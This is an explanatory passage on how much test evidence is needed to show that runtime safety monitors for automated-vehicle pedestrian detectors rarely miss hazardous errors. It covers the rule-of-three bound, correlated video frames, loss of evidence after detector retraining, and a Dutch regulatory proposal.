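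Checking that the vehicle is within its ODD supports a more modest claim, however, because the manufacturer still has to show that errors inside the ODD are rare enough. The check also works only for assumptions the vehicle can measure, such as visibility above 100 metres. The vehicle cannot measure whether every object on the road resembles the training data.

*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for a vehicle approaching a crosswalk. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of missing a pedestrian, but the vehicle cannot measure it directly and has to use substitutes, such as the detector's uncertainty, the weather and its own speed. Engineers then need evidence that these substitutes track the real miss rate, and many tracked it poorly in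 the recorded-data tests.

### Three hundred errors without a miss

To support a low miss rate, engineers need examples of hazardous misperceptions. Suppose the monitor catches all of n independent examples. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of such a perfect result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. A claim that the miss rate is under 1% needs about 300 examples with no misses, and considerably more if the monitor misses even one.

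| Errors the monitor missed | Examples needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Engineers have to set the number of examples in advance, because the 95% no longer holds if they keep adding examples after each miss until the result looks good.

Showing with 95% confidence that a particular monitor meets the 0.1% limit from the safety-case example would take about 3,000 examples with no misses. Luo and colleagues needed only about 1,000 for the same figure, but their guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration examples.

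By this standard, small tests provide little evidence. Ten successful runs with a pedestrian dummy are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even in the exact situation tested.

Hazardous errors are also hard to collect. In the test by Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 13 of 2,291 images inside the ODD contained one. At that rate, finding 300 would take about 53,000 labelled images from separate drives. A better detector makes fewer hazardous errors, so it takes longer to collect enough of them to prove that the monitor works. If a detector makes one in 1,000 hours, collecting 300 would take 300,000 hours of driving, and collecting 3,000 would take three million.

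Engineers can collect errors faster by staging or simulating difficult scenes, but the calculation then applies only to that mixture of scenes. A separate claim for fog, night or low sun needs its own 300 examples.

### Why video frames do not count separately

The 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues found would fill 160 frames at 10 frames per second, but the frames show the same vehicle, missed in the same light, so they amount to one example. If a monitor flagged all of them, that would be one success, which only rules out miss rates above 95%. Counting each frame as a separate success would wrongly support a claim that the miss rate is below 2%.

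A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent examples a set of frames is worth. With n frames in groups of k, and a correlation ρ between the results within a group, the effective number is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 300 frames come from ten episodes of 30 frames each, with a correlation of 0.9 between frames in the same episode, they are equivalent to about 11 independent frames. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 24%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent frames would give.

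It is safer to count each episode once, and to count it as caught only if the alarm came early enough for the fallback to work. Even separate episodes can be related, for instance when ten cars drive through the same fog bank.

### After the detector changes

The 300 examples are a sample of the errors one detector makes, and retraining the detector changes those errors. Terrosi and colleagues showed in simulations that a monitor's coverage can fall after retraining, even though the driving network has improved.

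Suppose a fifth of the retrained detector's hazardous errors are of new kinds. Even if the monitor still misses under 1% of the familiar kinds, nothing is known about the rest, and in the worst case it misses them all:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 ≈ 0.21

The evidence now supports only a miss rate of under 21%, compared with under 1% before. The monitor may be just as good as it was, but the evidence no longer shows this. In practice, engineers would also not know the share of new errors until they had tested the new detector.

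Engineers can run the new detector on the old recordings and test the monitor on whatever the detector now gets wrong. This is much cheaper than driving again, because the labels already exist. The test is misleading if the new detector was trained on images of the old failures, since it will then do unusually well on those scenes. Keeping a set of recordings out of training avoids this problem, at least until engineers have tuned several versions of the detector to do well on that set.

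Evidence that a visibility sensor recognises fog remains valid after the detector is retrained, but the operational design domain (ODD) may not. If the new detector needs 150 metres of visibility instead of 100, the monitor's limit will be too low, even if it measures visibility accurately.

How regulators should treat such updates is unsettled. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would assess how a manufacturer controls data, testing and model changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then not have to approve each model update again. That would be practical for companies that update their software often, but authorities would be relying on the manufacturer to notice when a new detector has invalidated the evidence for its monitor. They could reasonably require the manufacturer to measure the miss rate again before releasing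 any update whose safety case depends on it.
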